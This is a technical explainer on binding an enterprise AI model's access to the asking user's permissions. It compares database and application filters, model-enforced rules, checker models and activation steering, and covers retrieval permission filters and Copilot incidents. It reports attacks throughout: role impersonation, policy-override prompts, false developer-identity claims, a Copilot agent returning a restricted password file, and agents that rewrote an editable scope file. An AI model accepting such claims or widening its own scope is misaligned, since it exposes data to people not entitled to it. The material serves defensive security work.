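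They describe the argument as conditional, not as a machine-checked proof, and name four assumptions on which it depends.

The argument assumes **complete mediation**, which means that all data must leave through the path that applies the filter. Surapani and colleagues apply this security principle to assistants by asking for a check at each tool call, instead of a broad credential granted when the program starts. Baig and colleagues analysed their server's source code and found that every tool that touches the database goes through the filtered path. That finding covers only the version they analysed, and a tool added later could bypass the filter. At Hollin, the assumption has to hold for the document search, the personnel database and the shared memory. If the host fetches memory notes without a filter, the argument does not cover those notes.

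The groups in the token must match the access the company intended to grant. The server can verify that Hollin's identity provider put Ines in a group, but it can't verify that she should be in it.

Nobody may change the scope after the server sets it. Some databases can keep it read-only for the length of a connection. MySQL, which the hotel system uses, stores it in a variable that the application's login can overwrite at any time, so an attacker who could run commands on that connection might widen the scope. In the paper's experiment, some agents rewrote an unsigned scope file that they were able to edit.

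A connection that carries one user's scope must never serve another user. Opening a database connection takes time, so programs usually keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. If Ruth's request sets her scope on a connection, and Ines's request uses that connection before it is reset, Ines gets Ruth's payroll rights. The query is correct and nothing in the log looks odd. Baig and colleagues suspect that attempts to speed up the system are the most likely cause of this fault.

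They avoid it by opening a new connection for each request. They had called the added delay negligible, but withdrew the claim after measuring it. Connecting and setting the scope took a median of 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. The traffic crossed a private network link, so the delay would be shorter for a server next to its database. A connection pool that resets the scope each time a connection is reused would avoid most of the delay, but they did not build one because a faulty reset would cause the same leak they were trying to prevent.

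The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removes only one kind of stored state between the assistant and a tool server. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* announces that the protocol no longer has sessions, but a tool server can still keep a pool of database connections.

### Filtering in the database or in the application

Hollin has to decide which software adds the filter. If each tool adds its own, 30 tools that each use 20 tables create up to 600 places where a developer could forget it. A query with a missing filter returns too many rows without raising an error. Baig and colleagues compare two ways to add the filter in a single place.

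One approach puts the filter inside the database. The application's login has no rights to the underlying tables and can read only views, which are stored queries that return the rows within the current scope. Some databases, such as PostgreSQL and SQL Server, have a built-in feature called row-level security that offers the same protection. Another approach leaves the database as it is and sends all queries through one module of the application, which adds the filter and rejects hand-written queries from other parts of the program.

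| | Filter in the database | Filter in application code |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | New views and restricted logins | None |
| A developer forgets the filter | Impossible | The program stops with an error |
| Code goes around the filter | The database refuses the query | The query returns everybody's records |
| Median time for a user with 20 hotels | 1.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

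The third row matters most for the threat model. Suppose a developer at Hollin writes a report tool that opens its own connection with the assistant's login. If the filter is in the database, the tool fails on its first run and someone fixes it, but if the filter is in the application, the tool works and returns Ruth's salary to Ines. Baig and colleagues thought this difference serious enough that their software won't start until an operator chooses one of the two locations.

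Their production system uses the application module because they did not have approval to change the live database. They saw the database block a query that bypassed the filter, but only on a local copy. There is therefore less evidence for the stronger design than for the weaker one. However, databases routinely deny logins access to tables, so the result probably carries over to the live database.

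The difference in speed may not hold in other setups. With the module, the time rose from about 1.1 seconds at 10 hotels to 10 seconds at 15, because the database switched to a different way of searching. The researchers attribute this to a missing index, but could not add one to check.

Hollin's document search resembles the application arrangement. The search service's login can read every chunk, and the service adds the permission filter to each search. Code that bypassed the service and queried the index directly would find the salary file, however well the personnel database is protected.

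### Reading the token correctly

A valid signature shows that the claims are genuine, but the server still has to interpret them correctly. Baig and colleagues found two faults in this step during development. Their group names contain a hotel's number, and the code that read the number accepted decimal digits from any script. A group name written with Arabic-Indic digits looked different to an administrator from one written with 0 to 9, but the server converted both to the same number and gave both groups' members the same rights. At Hollin, members of what looked like a separate group could have gained payroll's access. The repaired code accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros.

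The other fault concerned group names that the server can't interpret. Ignoring a bad name can only reduce someone's access, but the user then sees a malfunction and nobody looks for a security problem. Baig and colleagues therefore had the server refuse the whole token. That rule locked out a real user, because an administrator can attach someone to the wrong level of the group tree with one misplaced click. The server now skips and records group names caused by that mistake, and refuses the token for any other name it can't interpret. When they altered group claims in seven ways, the server refused six and skipped the seventh, and none of the changes widened anyone's access.

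A separate set of seven tests checked whether the running server would turn away bad credentials. The requests had:

- no token;
- an identity stated only in a header;
- a malformed or expired token;
- claims widened after signing;
- a token that declared itself unsigned;
- a corrupted signature;
- an inserted claim to every hotel.

The server answered each of these requests with 401, the standard HTTP code for a request without valid credentials. These rejections cover the obvious ways Ines could alter her token or pose as Ruth in a header.

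The seven tests check only whether the server refuses requests, so a server that refused everybody would have passed them all. Baig and colleagues did not create a valid token to check that the server accepts it and applies the right scope. They did pass one real user's group claims through the code that reads them and on to the database, which returned no rows from outside that user's hotels, but they tested only that user and skipped the login check. None of the seven requests carried a genuine token issued for a different service, which is the case the protocol's audience rule covers. Hollin could test this case by sending the personnel service the token that Ines uses for the assistant, which the service should reject.

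## Asking the model itself to enforce permissions

Hollin's server could identify Ines correctly and still put the salary file in the model's input, along with an instruction not to reveal it to her. The model would then have to enforce the permissions. Developers can write the rules into the system prompt, have a second model check the first, train a model on the company's roles, or alter its internal calculations while it writes. Researchers have evaluated all four methods, mostly on small models, and each let restricted information through in at least some tests.

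### Rules in the system prompt

The simplest version adds a few lines to the system prompt that state the user's role and what that role may see. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built a synthetic set of 11,000 questions for a company with five departments, then attacked the models with prompts in which the user posed as someone in another role. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

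| Model | No access rules | Rules in the prompt | Steered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.4% | 31.0% | 8.4% |

The figures without rules are unsurprising, since those models had no instruction to refuse. Rules in the prompt cut the success rate by about two thirds, but more than one attack in four still succeeded.

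Even with no rules and no attacker, the models seldom used restricted terms, with a violation rate of 2.5% to 4.7%. Zhang and colleagues report that steering reduced violations by 86.5%, but that reduction starts from this low rate. Their formal model also produces answers from only the question and the user's permission class, without retrieved documents. The study therefore mainly measures whether answers keep to a department's subject matter.

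*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to the salary file. It gave a model a medical record and a question about it, and the model had to answer using only the fields that the user's permission level covers. An answer counted as a leak if it contained text from a forbidden field. Without rules in the prompt, both models tested leaked in about 97% of cases. Adding rules reduced this to 9.0% for LLaMA3.1-8B but only to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The rules also made Qwen's permitted answers worse, lowering their F1 score (a measure of how well they matched the correct fields) from 0.77 to 0.54.

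Given the same kind of rule, one model leaked at almost five times the rate of another model of similar size. If Hollin relied on prompt rules, switching to a cheaper model could change what Ines can read.

### A second model that checks the first

A company can instead separate answering a request from deciding whether to allow it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) compares the two arrangements on models that turn questions into database queries. In the single-step version, one model receives the question, the database's structure and the access policy, and either writes a query or refuses. In the two-step version, one model writes the query without seeing the policy, and a second model then checks the query against the user's permissions.

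One of the paper's examples could come from Hollin. A user who was allowed to see the names of employees and departments, but not salaries, asked for average salaries. The single-step model wrote a query that read the salary column. The checker detected the column and denied access.

Klisura and colleagues scored the decisions with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both leaks and needless refusals. With no worked examples in the prompt, a GPT-4o-mini checker raised the score for all four models on both datasets. On the simpler dataset, Mistral-7B went from 0.60 to 0.87 and GPT-4o-mini from 0.80 to 0.88. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the checker than without it. The score also depended on which model did the checking, falling to about 0.67 when LLaMA 3.1 or Mistral-7B checked GPT-4o-mini's queries.

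Longer policies made every arrangement less reliable. The two-step version's F1 score fell from 0.90 on policies averaging 2,700 characters to 0.69 on policies averaging 22,700. Hollin's ACLs, written out for every document, would be far longer than that. The study also reports that the checker's leakage rate rose from 5.5% to 33%, but the fall in F1 is safer evidence, because the leakage figure is hard to reconcile with the checker's reported recall of 0.974 on long policies. If that recall means the checker refused 97.4% of forbidden queries, a third of them cannot have got through.

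Smaller models had another fault. Mistral-7B sometimes began its reply with a refusal and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. The host would block the query if it checked only for the refusal, but not if it ran any query it found.

Klisura and colleagues wrote an ordinary program to decide which answers were right. It compares the tables and columns in a query with the user's permissions, which is the same job they were asking the models to do. They also wrote their policies in the permission language of PostgreSQL, a database that enforces such rules itself when a query runs under the user's own login. Hollin therefore has little reason to let a model make this decision for the personnel database. The study also used ordinary benchmark questions, not attempts to get past a rule. If we assume that an attacker controls the first model, Ines would write the query that the checker reads.

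### Training the model on roles

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for imaginary companies with 20 roles each. A program puts the user's role in front of every question. The researchers trained one set of models only to grant or deny the request, and another to answer it or refuse.

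The best models made the right decision about 90% of the time, but that figure overstates how well they blocked forbidden requests, because it also counts the permitted requests they correctly granted. On average, the models wrongly granted between 20% and 50% of forbidden requests, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the model also had to write the answer.

Most models rejected nearly all forbidden requests from roles that did not exist in the company. Ines is a harder case because she is a real employee asking for something that belongs to another role. The models rejected between 50% and 80% of such requests. They also misread damaged role labels, such as "01.02" in place of "1.2", and on average rejected between about a third and two thirds of the requests with these labels. The server that Baig and colleagues built for their hotels rejects leading zeros with an ordinary rule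 in its code.

Ines cannot change the role the program inserts, but she can type text that looks like it. Almheiri and colleagues tested one 3-billion-parameter model with false claims of authority, imitated role labels and commands to disregard the policy. The model resisted 70% of these prompts, and 87% after training on similar ones. The test used the same kinds of prompt as the training, so an unfamiliar kind might succeed more often.

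Fine-tuning also carried over poorly to unfamiliar data in the study by Klisura and colleagues. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 0.93 on databases from the collection it had trained on and 0.66 on a different collection, well below the two-step version. This matters at Hollin because permissions change all the time. When Ruth moves to another department, the server can insert her new role at once, but what the model learned about each role's access stays in its weights until somebody retrains it. Almheiri and colleagues did not test changes to roles after training. Fine-tuning a model to answer payroll's questions may also store the salaries in its weights.

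*Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) proposes a newer design where the question, the retrieved context and the available tools all carry permission labels, and the model reasons about access before it answers. This may help the model decide what a question really requires. But a server that can correctly label a retrieved passage can also use that label to keep the passage out of the model's context.

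### Steering the model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long vector of numbers, called an activation. Zhang and colleagues found that the same question produces noticeably different activations in the middle layers when the model answers for different departments. Their method uses this difference to move an answer towards what the user is allowed to see, without retraining the model.

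They begin by running sample questions for each department through the model. For department *p* and layer *l*, they average the activations at the last token of each question:

$$\mathbf{c}_p^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D_p}\left[h^{(l)}(q)\right]$$

Here D_p is the set of sample questions for the department and h is the activation. The average **c** is the activation anchor, a typical activation for someone with that department's permissions.

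When Ines asks a question, the system measures how far its activations lie from the anchor for sales. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the system adds a steering vector to the activation:

$$v^{(l)} = \alpha\left(\mathbf{c}_p^{(l)} - h^{(l)}\right) - \beta \sum_{j \in P_{\text{unauth}}} \left(\mathbf{c}_j^{(l)} - h^{(l)}\right)$$

The first term pulls the activation towards the sales anchor, and the sum pushes it away from the anchors of departments whose data Ines may not see. The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to only 0.02, because stronger repulsion did little to reduce violations. Steering reduced the success rate of role impersonation to between 8% and 10%, but answers took 10% to 25% longer.

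One anchor per department describes a person's rights only coarsely. Ines is allowed to read her own personnel record but not a colleague's, although both work in sales. Zhang and colleagues expect difficulty where permissions overlap or a question combines data from several departments.

Sun and colleagues look for a permission subspace, a small set of directions along which a change of permissions alters the activations most. They ran the same record and question with and without a statement of the user's permissions and compared the results. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a matrix R with 32 rows, one for each direction it will control, and uses it to reduce the activation h to 32 numbers, z = Rh. It changes those numbers according to the user's permission level *k* and converts the change back:

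$$\phi_k(h) = h + \alpha R^{\top}\left(\psi_k(z) - z\right)$$

The function ψ holds what PERMIT has learned about level *k*. In the "offset" version it is

$$\psi_k(z) = W_k z + b_k$$

with a trained matrix W and vector b for each level. The rest of the activation stays as it was, which is meant to preserve the model's fluency and its permitted answers. Another version, the "gated" one, multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a factor between 0 and 1.

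The offset version leaked in none of the test answers on LLaMA3.1-8B and in 2.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The gated version leaked in 0.1% on LLaMA and 11% on Qwen. Sun and colleagues tested attack prompts only on LLaMA, where the offset version leaked in 1.0% of cases and putting rules in the prompt led to leaks in 14%.

This is a large improvement over prompt rules, and on LLaMA the permitted answers were about as good. But the test set held only about 300 questions for each permission level, so finding no leaks does not establish that the leak rate is zero. The leak test also looked for matching text, so an answer that gave a forbidden salary as "a little over forty thousand" could pass.

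### When the model accepts a false identity

Prompt rules and role-aware training put the server's statement of Ines's role into the same input as her own messages, so she can contradict it. In the test by Abbas and Xu, three of five assistants accepted a false claim to be their developer after marking a quiz that they had written themselves. Abbas and Xu describe the circularity like this, where M is the model, U the user and R the role the user claims:

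$$M(R) \to Q, \qquad U(Q) \to A, \qquad M(Q, A) \to \text{Auth}_M(U, R)$$

The model writes the questions, the user answers them, and the model decides from both whether the user has the role. The researchers tailored their answers to each model's questions, combining documented information about the model's family with detailed engineering explanations. Harder questions would not solve the problem, because the user could get the answers from a colleague, a leaked document or another model.

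Accepting the claim is different from being able to release data because of it. Suppose Ines persuades Hollin's assistant that she is Ruth. What she gains depends on where the salary data are and what guards them:

| Where the salary data are | What happens if the model accepts the claim |
|---|---|
| The permission filter removed them before the model ran | The model has no salary to reveal |
| Behind a tool that uses Ines's delegated token | The database rejects the request |
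| Behind a tool that uses a service account, with no check by the host | The tool can return them |
| In the model's input, under a rule not to reveal them | The answer can quote them |

A model that accepts a false claim can also make things up. Llama 3.2 went on to describe its own settings and infrastructure, and some of the details did not fit the researchers' Windows computer. They treated these statements as invented rather than leaked. Hollin's assistant might similarly give Ines an invented salary for Ruth. An investigator would need the log of retrieved records to tell whether the salary was invented or leaked.

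Abbas and Xu also warn that an application might copy the model's conclusion into its memory or a summary, although they did not observe this happening. If Hollin's assistant saved a note that Ines was covering for Ruth, it could treat the note as fact in a later conversation. Abbas and Xu recommend storing every role with its issuer and expiry date, in fields that neither the user's words nor the model's output can change.

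### What a filter cannot do

Sun and colleagues argue that ordinary access control decides whether information reaches the model, but not how the model then uses it. This gives developers of these methods a reasonable answer to the objection that the salary file should never have reached the model. Suppose Ruth, who is allowed to read the salary file, asks for a draft of an all-staff message about average pay. The filter lets the file through but doesn't stop the draft from naming individuals. A model steered towards what all staff are allowed to see could leave the names out.

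Steering can also produce partial answers. In an example from Sun and colleagues, four users ask for the same patient's personal details. The least privileged user learns only that the visit concerned a health matter. The next learns the patient's age, sex and symptoms, the third also gets the name, and the most privileged gets the address and telephone number. A filter that works on whole documents would have to give each user the full document or none of it.

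That example supports steering less than it appears to, because the record lists the name, telephone number and address under separate headings, and an ordinary program could delete those lines before the model ran. The case for steering is stronger with a letter where somebody mentions a colleague's salary in a paragraph about something else. ACLs don't cover single sentences, and a program may not recognise the one to delete.

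Ruth's message is also a much easier problem than Ines's attack, because Ruth is not trying to make the model fail and can read the draft before she sends it. If steering catches most of the names, it saves her some work. Sun and colleagues recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access control, not a replacement, and claim no formal guarantee. PERMIT also needs the user's permission level from outside the model, so Hollin would still have to bind each request to an identity on the server.

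### Trying again after a refusal

Ines can ask as many times as she likes. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, if each one succeeds independently with probability *p*, the number she needs for a chance *c* of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up. The rates below all come from tests on Llama models, but from three different datasets, so they do not rank the methods against one another.

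| Defence | Attack success rate | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-specific training (Almheiri and colleagues) | 30% | 2 | 13 |
| The same, with attacks in the training data | 13% | 5 | 34 |
| Rules in the prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.8% | 3 | 15 |
| Activation anchors (Zhang and colleagues) | 9.3% | 8 | 48 |
| Rules in the prompt (Sun and colleagues) | 14% | 5 | 31 |
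| PERMIT, offset version (Sun and colleagues) | 1% | 69 | 459 |

Real attempts are not independent. Sun and colleagues set their models to always give the same answer to the same input, so repeating a failed prompt word for word would fail again. Some records may also be much harder to extract than others. But all three studies used prepared prompts, and Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions, although the attacker in their threat model can learn from each reply. Someone who changes her approach after every refusal will probably need fewer attempts than the table shows.

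Better models might lower these rates a good deal. The tests of permission rules used GPT-4o-mini and open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are far behind the best models of 2026. Abbas and Xu used some recent assistants, including Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5, but they tested identity claims and gave the models no restricted documents to protect. Even at a lower rate, Ines would just need more attempts, and a script could send them. A permission filter that works correctly keeps the salary file out of the model's input every time, so repeated requests wouldn't help her.

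## Searching documents: permission filters and files shared too widely

The permission filter can keep the salary file from Ines only if the search index records who may read it. The index holds copies of Hollin's documents and their permissions. The copied permissions can be incomplete or out of date, or they can accurately reflect a permission that Hollin should never have granted.

### How an ACL reaches each passage

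Suppose Hollin keeps its files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage and sharing system, and searches them with Azure AI Search, a Microsoft search service for developers. A SharePoint file often has no ACL of its own. It inherits permissions from its folder, the folder from its library and the library from its site, unless somebody has set different permissions at a lower level. The indexing program has to work out the effective ACL that results from all these levels.

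According to Microsoft, the indexer does this when it reads a file, and writes the result into separate fields for users and groups. It also splits the file into chunks. The search tests and returns chunks rather than whole files, so the developer must make sure that every chunk gets a copy of both fields. If the salary file yields sixty chunks, all sixty need the payroll group's identifier.

When Ines asks a question, the service takes her user identifier from her token and fetches her groups from Microsoft Graph. It then adds a filter of its own to whatever query the application sent, as Microsoft describes. Let G(u) be the groups that user u belongs to, and let U_c and G_c be the users and groups listed on chunk c. The chunk passes if

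$$u \in U_c \quad \text{or} \quad G(u) \cap G_c \neq \varnothing$$

The salary file's chunks list only payroll. Ines belongs to all staff and sales support, so none of them passes.

The developer also must decide how the filter handles a chunk with no ACL fields. A filter that fails closed blocks it, and one that fails open lets it through. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, includes a test of a filter that fails open. Filtering before retrieval blocked unauthorized documents when the labels were complete. With 12.5% of the labels missing, the model again copied forbidden text word for word, at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%, close to the share of missing labels.

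A query sent without a user token can expose more documents than a missing label can. In two 2025 preview versions of Azure AI Search, such a query returned every document if the application used the service's own key. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and the query now returns only documents that are open to everyone. If the service can't evaluate the permissions, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list.

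Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a comparable search service. Its *Document-level access controls* warns developers that the service's filter is "not a security boundary", because the application tells the service which user is asking and the service cannot verify it. Hollin's host therefore has to take the user's identity from Ines's verified session.

### Ten passages, eight of them forbidden

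Ines asks how Hollin calculates commission for part-time sales staff. The search returns the ten closest passages, eight from payroll documents and two from the staff handbook. If the permission filter runs after the search, it removes the eight payroll passages and leaves the two from the handbook.

Suppose that five passages Ines is allowed to read would help answer the question, but three of them ranked below tenth place. The search returned only the other two, so its recall, the share of relevant permitted passages that it found, is 2/5. If the filter runs before the search, the search compares only passages Ines is allowed to read, and all five can then fit into the ten places.

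The search could instead fetch more candidates and filter those. If a share *p* of the nearest passages is permitted, getting *k* permitted ones takes about

$$n = \frac{k}{p}$$

candidates. Ines needs 50 candidates for ten results when *p* is 20%, and 1,000 when it is 1%. The share is likely to be lowest for sensitive subjects, because the forbidden documents lie close to exactly those questions.

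The shortfall can also show Ines that restricted passages exist. If the assistant reports "2 of 10 results shown", she knows that eight passages near her question are hidden from her. She might notice a large shortfall when she asks about redundancies in sales support and none when she asks about other departments. Hiding the count helps somewhat, but an unusually thin answer can give the same hint. Filtering by permission first avoids the problem, because passages she can't read never take up any of the ten places.

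Late filtering can even change the order of the permitted results. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes such a fault in Engram, a memory system for AI agents. Its reranker, the component that re-orders the first results, raised the score of documents that share names with other candidates. If a document has score *s* and deg such links, its new score is

$$s' = s + \alpha \, \frac{\text{deg}}{\text{deg}_{\max}}$$

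where deg_max is the highest number of links in the pool and α sets the size of the boost. The reranker ran before the ACL filter, so it counted links to another user's private documents.

In an invented example, handbook passage A scores 0.70 and passage B scores 0.68, each links only to the other, and α is 0.1. Both gain 0.1, and A stays first. If three payroll documents that mention the same manager as B are added, B has four links and A still has one, so B rises to 0.78 and A only to 0.725. The filter then deletes the payroll documents, but B stays first. Engram's developers fixed the fault by dropping forbidden documents before the reranker runs. Ines would learn little from one such swap, particularly if the assistant shows her only a finished answer, but a system that displays scores would make the comparison easier.

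There is some evidence that filtering first doesn't make the results worse. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested this on stored agent memories. Its two filtered designs assembled 200,000 model inputs, none of which contained a forbidden item, whereas an unfiltered search put forbidden items into 82% of its 100,000 inputs. The filtered designs also retrieved more of the material the user was entitled to, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

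A filter that ran after the search did equally well in that experiment. However, it had 20 candidates to draw on and there were only eight distractors, so it never ran out of permitted items and Ines's shortfall could not have occurred.

Even when the results are the same, a late filter leaves less room for error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it "insufficient alone", because the forbidden passage has already been retrieved from the store and only that filter keeps it from the model. Its recommended design for a claims officer filters during the search, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate part of the store. Hollin could treat payroll's documents the same way.

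### What permission-aware search costs

A search limited to the documents Ines is allowed to read isn't necessarily faster, even though it has fewer passages to consider. Comparing a question with every vector in a large collection takes too long, so vector databases use approximate indexes. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to similar ones, and the search follows these links towards the vectors closest to the question. For Ines, the links also run through vectors from documents she isn't allowed to read. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that when a user has narrow rights, a search over one shared index spends most of its computation on vectors it then has to discard.

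Hollin could build a separate index for each role, which would leave nothing to filter. It would then have to store the staff handbook once for every role. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, measured the cost of this duplication as

$$\text{storage overhead} = \frac{\sum_i |\pi_i|}{|D|}$$

where D is the set of documents and π_i are the partitions, the groups of documents that each have their own index. One index per role needed 27 times the storage of a shared index. Going further and building one per user could multiply storage by more than 50 again while less than doubling the speed.

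HoneyBee copies a document into a second partition only where the gain in speed justifies the extra storage. It answered queries up to six times faster than a shared index protected by PostgreSQL's row-level security, and used 1.4 times the storage.

Row-level security suits the personnel database but works less well for document search. In the setup that Zhong and colleagues tested, PostgreSQL applied it after the vector index had picked its candidates. This is safe because forbidden passages stay inside the database, but Ines could get two results instead of ten unless the search retrieves more candidates.

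| Design | Passages for Ines's question | Storage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared index, filter afterwards | Two, unless the search fetches more | One copy | Short results, or slow searches for users with narrow rights |
| One index per role | Up to ten | 27 times as much in Zhong and colleagues' tests | A changed permission has to reach every copy |
| Overlapping partitions | Up to ten, with some filtering | 1.4 times as much for the sixfold gain | Someone has to plan and maintain the partitions |

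### Permissions that change after indexing

Suppose HR finds the copy of the salary file in the all-staff folder and restricts the folder. Ines can no longer open the file in SharePoint, but the index still holds the old ACL.

Early preview versions of Microsoft's SharePoint indexer recorded a file's permissions only when they first read the file. The May 2026 preview updates them on every successful run, but only for items with permissions of their own. If someone changes the permissions on a folder, library or site, the index keeps the old permissions for the files that inherit them until somebody requests a resynchronization. Hollin's assistant could therefore keep quoting the salary file to Ines after HR believed it had fixed the mistake.

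Changes in group membership are easier to handle because each chunk lists the group, not its members. If Ruth leaves payroll, nobody has to rewrite the salary file's chunks, because Azure AI Search looks up her current groups when she asks a question. Groups inside other groups need care, though AWS says its service resolves them. An index that ignored the nesting would hide files from people entitled to them. Users would probably report that error, unlike one that showed them too much.

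For SharePoint files, AWS checks permissions twice. It filters by the ACLs from its last crawl of the site, then asks SharePoint whether the user may still open each candidate:

$$\text{Returned} \subseteq E_{\text{crawl}}(u) \cap E_{\text{now}}(u)$$

Under this rule, a revoked permission should take effect soon after SharePoint records it, typically within about two minutes, while a newly granted one has to wait for the next crawl. Errors from an outdated index therefore mostly deny access, which is safer than wrongly granting it. Microsoft also offers a way to query SharePoint directly and apply SharePoint's own permissions, so the developer doesn't have to keep a separate copy of the ACLs up to date.

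A delay of this kind probably affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Goldberg reports in *How We Discovered an Attack in Copilot's File Permissions* that someone who had lost access to a file could still get details of its contents by asking Copilot. He thinks the likely cause was a lag between the permission change and Copilot's update, and says Microsoft has since fixed the problem. His employer, Knostic, sells protection against this sort of leak. The post does not give the length of the delay, so it is hard to judge how long someone could have exploited it.

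### Documents with more than one audience

An ACL normally covers a whole document. A quarterly sales report might contain nineteen pages that Ines needs and one that lists each colleague's bonus. Every chunk inherits the report's ACL, so Hollin can let her search either all twenty pages or none. The reliable fix is to move the bonus page into its own file or give its chunks a narrower ACL.

Hollin might prefer to leave the report whole and scan the answers for copied bonus figures, but in tests reported in *Protection Is Not One Event*, defences that stopped word-for-word copying still leaked many of the underlying facts. On one guarded model, Qwen3-8B, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts with a single question, but 48.3% by the third question when each question built on the previous answer.

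Summaries create the opposite problem, because one text now draws on several ACLs. If the assistant summarizes documents d₁ to d_n and Hollin indexes the result, the safe rule is

$$\text{Readers}(\text{summary}) = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} \text{Readers}(d_i)$$

A summary based on the handbook and the salary file should be open only to payroll. If it takes the permissions of the folder where someone saved it, everyone at Hollin may be able to find it. Microsoft warns that some processing features of its indexer do not carry document permissions into the index, so a developer can lose them without changing the filter.

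A file's title can reveal a fact even when its text stays hidden. Microsoft lets companies attach sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to files and use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from processing files with certain labels. In the preview version Microsoft documents, Copilot leaves a labelled file's content out of its answer but can still cite the file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about a made-up "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content.

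That reply is harmless when the person asking can already open the email, as the tester could. The same reply about a file outside E(Ines) would confirm to her that the project exists. An assistant should give her the same answer whether a restricted file matches her question or no file does. AWS's service silently omits forbidden documents, which hides their existence but makes faulty permissions harder to diagnose.

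### A file the browser would not open

Some permissions grant only partial access. SharePoint's "Restricted View" permission, for example, lets a user view a file in the browser but not download it. In *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint*, Barradell-Johns (2025) describes a security test in which his team had only this permission for a file of passwords. SharePoint blocked every attempt to open the file, in the browser or otherwise, but the site's Copilot agent returned the full text, including the password for an encrypted spreadsheet.

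The user had the right to view the file under SharePoint's rules, so this was not clearly a failure of the permission filter. Barradell-Johns had not yet worked out why the browser refused. The agent did clearly bypass the ban on taking a copy, because anyone can copy text out of a chat. The filter apparently treated permission to view the file as permission to receive its text, and Restricted View depends on keeping those separate.

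Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) replied that correct permissions, the DLP policy and a setting called Restricted Content Discovery can all limit what Copilot reaches. The setting hides a site from Copilot and might well have prevented the disclosure, but only if the company had switched it on, as the reply concedes.

### When every check works

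Ines may be able to reach the payroll copy without any of these faults. Until HR restricts the folder, the copy is in E(Ines), so the filter lets it through. This is oversharing, meaning that permissions are wider than the data's owner intended.

The copy may have sat there for years without anyone outside payroll reading it. If it were named "FY26_comp_final_v3", Ines would have to guess a word in the name or the text to find it with an ordinary search, then open the right file among many results. Barradell-Johns lists this as a practical obstacle for attackers, who often don't know a company's project names and other jargon.

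Vector search compares meanings, so a question about what people in sales earn can bring up the file even if it shares no words with the file's name. The assistant then reads the spreadsheet and picks out the figures. Ines could also bring up the same rows without looking for salaries, by asking how commission works.

Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, made a similar point in comments reported by People Matters. He argued that companies built their permission systems assuming that enough inconvenience would deter curious employees, but agents don't tire. He said he had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to the wrong staff, but gave no number. Hollin's ACLs had always allowed Ines to read the copy, but the assistant let her find it with one sentence instead of an afternoon of searching that she was unlikely to do.

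Two surveys from 2026 give an idea of how many companies are in this position. Both come from vendors of Microsoft 365 management tools and rely on what respondents said about their own organizations.

Syskit surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organizations with at least 500 employees. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing first. A third had files shared with "Everyone", and 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff. While 83% claimed to know exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour.

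Syskit also found that 90% had experienced or suspected a security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive permissions in the past two years, including 39% with a confirmed incident. The question was not limited to AI assistants, so neither figure measures leaks through Copilot.

CoreView surveyed security leaders and found that two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears of exposing confidential data. That figure counts short delays and outright cancellations together. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 73% of that group, or just under half of all respondents, worried specifically that AI would surface confidential information from inside the company. The survey shows that the people who approve these projects worry about oversharing, but it isn't evidence that any files leaked.

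### The confidentially labelled emails

In early 2026 a different control failed when Copilot Chat summarized some emails labelled confidential, despite DLP policies that companies had set to keep Copilot away from such emails. Customers reported the fault on 21 January. In a 3 February advisory quoted by Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

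A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro: "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized ..." That is consistent with the affected emails, which the user had written and which were in the user's own folders. Copilot might have summarized Ruth's draft about a pay dispute for Ruth herself, but the fault did not let Ines see it.

If L is the set of items that the label policy excludes, then Copilot should use only

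$$E(u) \setminus L$$

when it answers user u. With the policy broken, Copilot can use all of E(u). The label policy failed but identity binding held, so the incident should not count as a case of Copilot mistaking one user for another.

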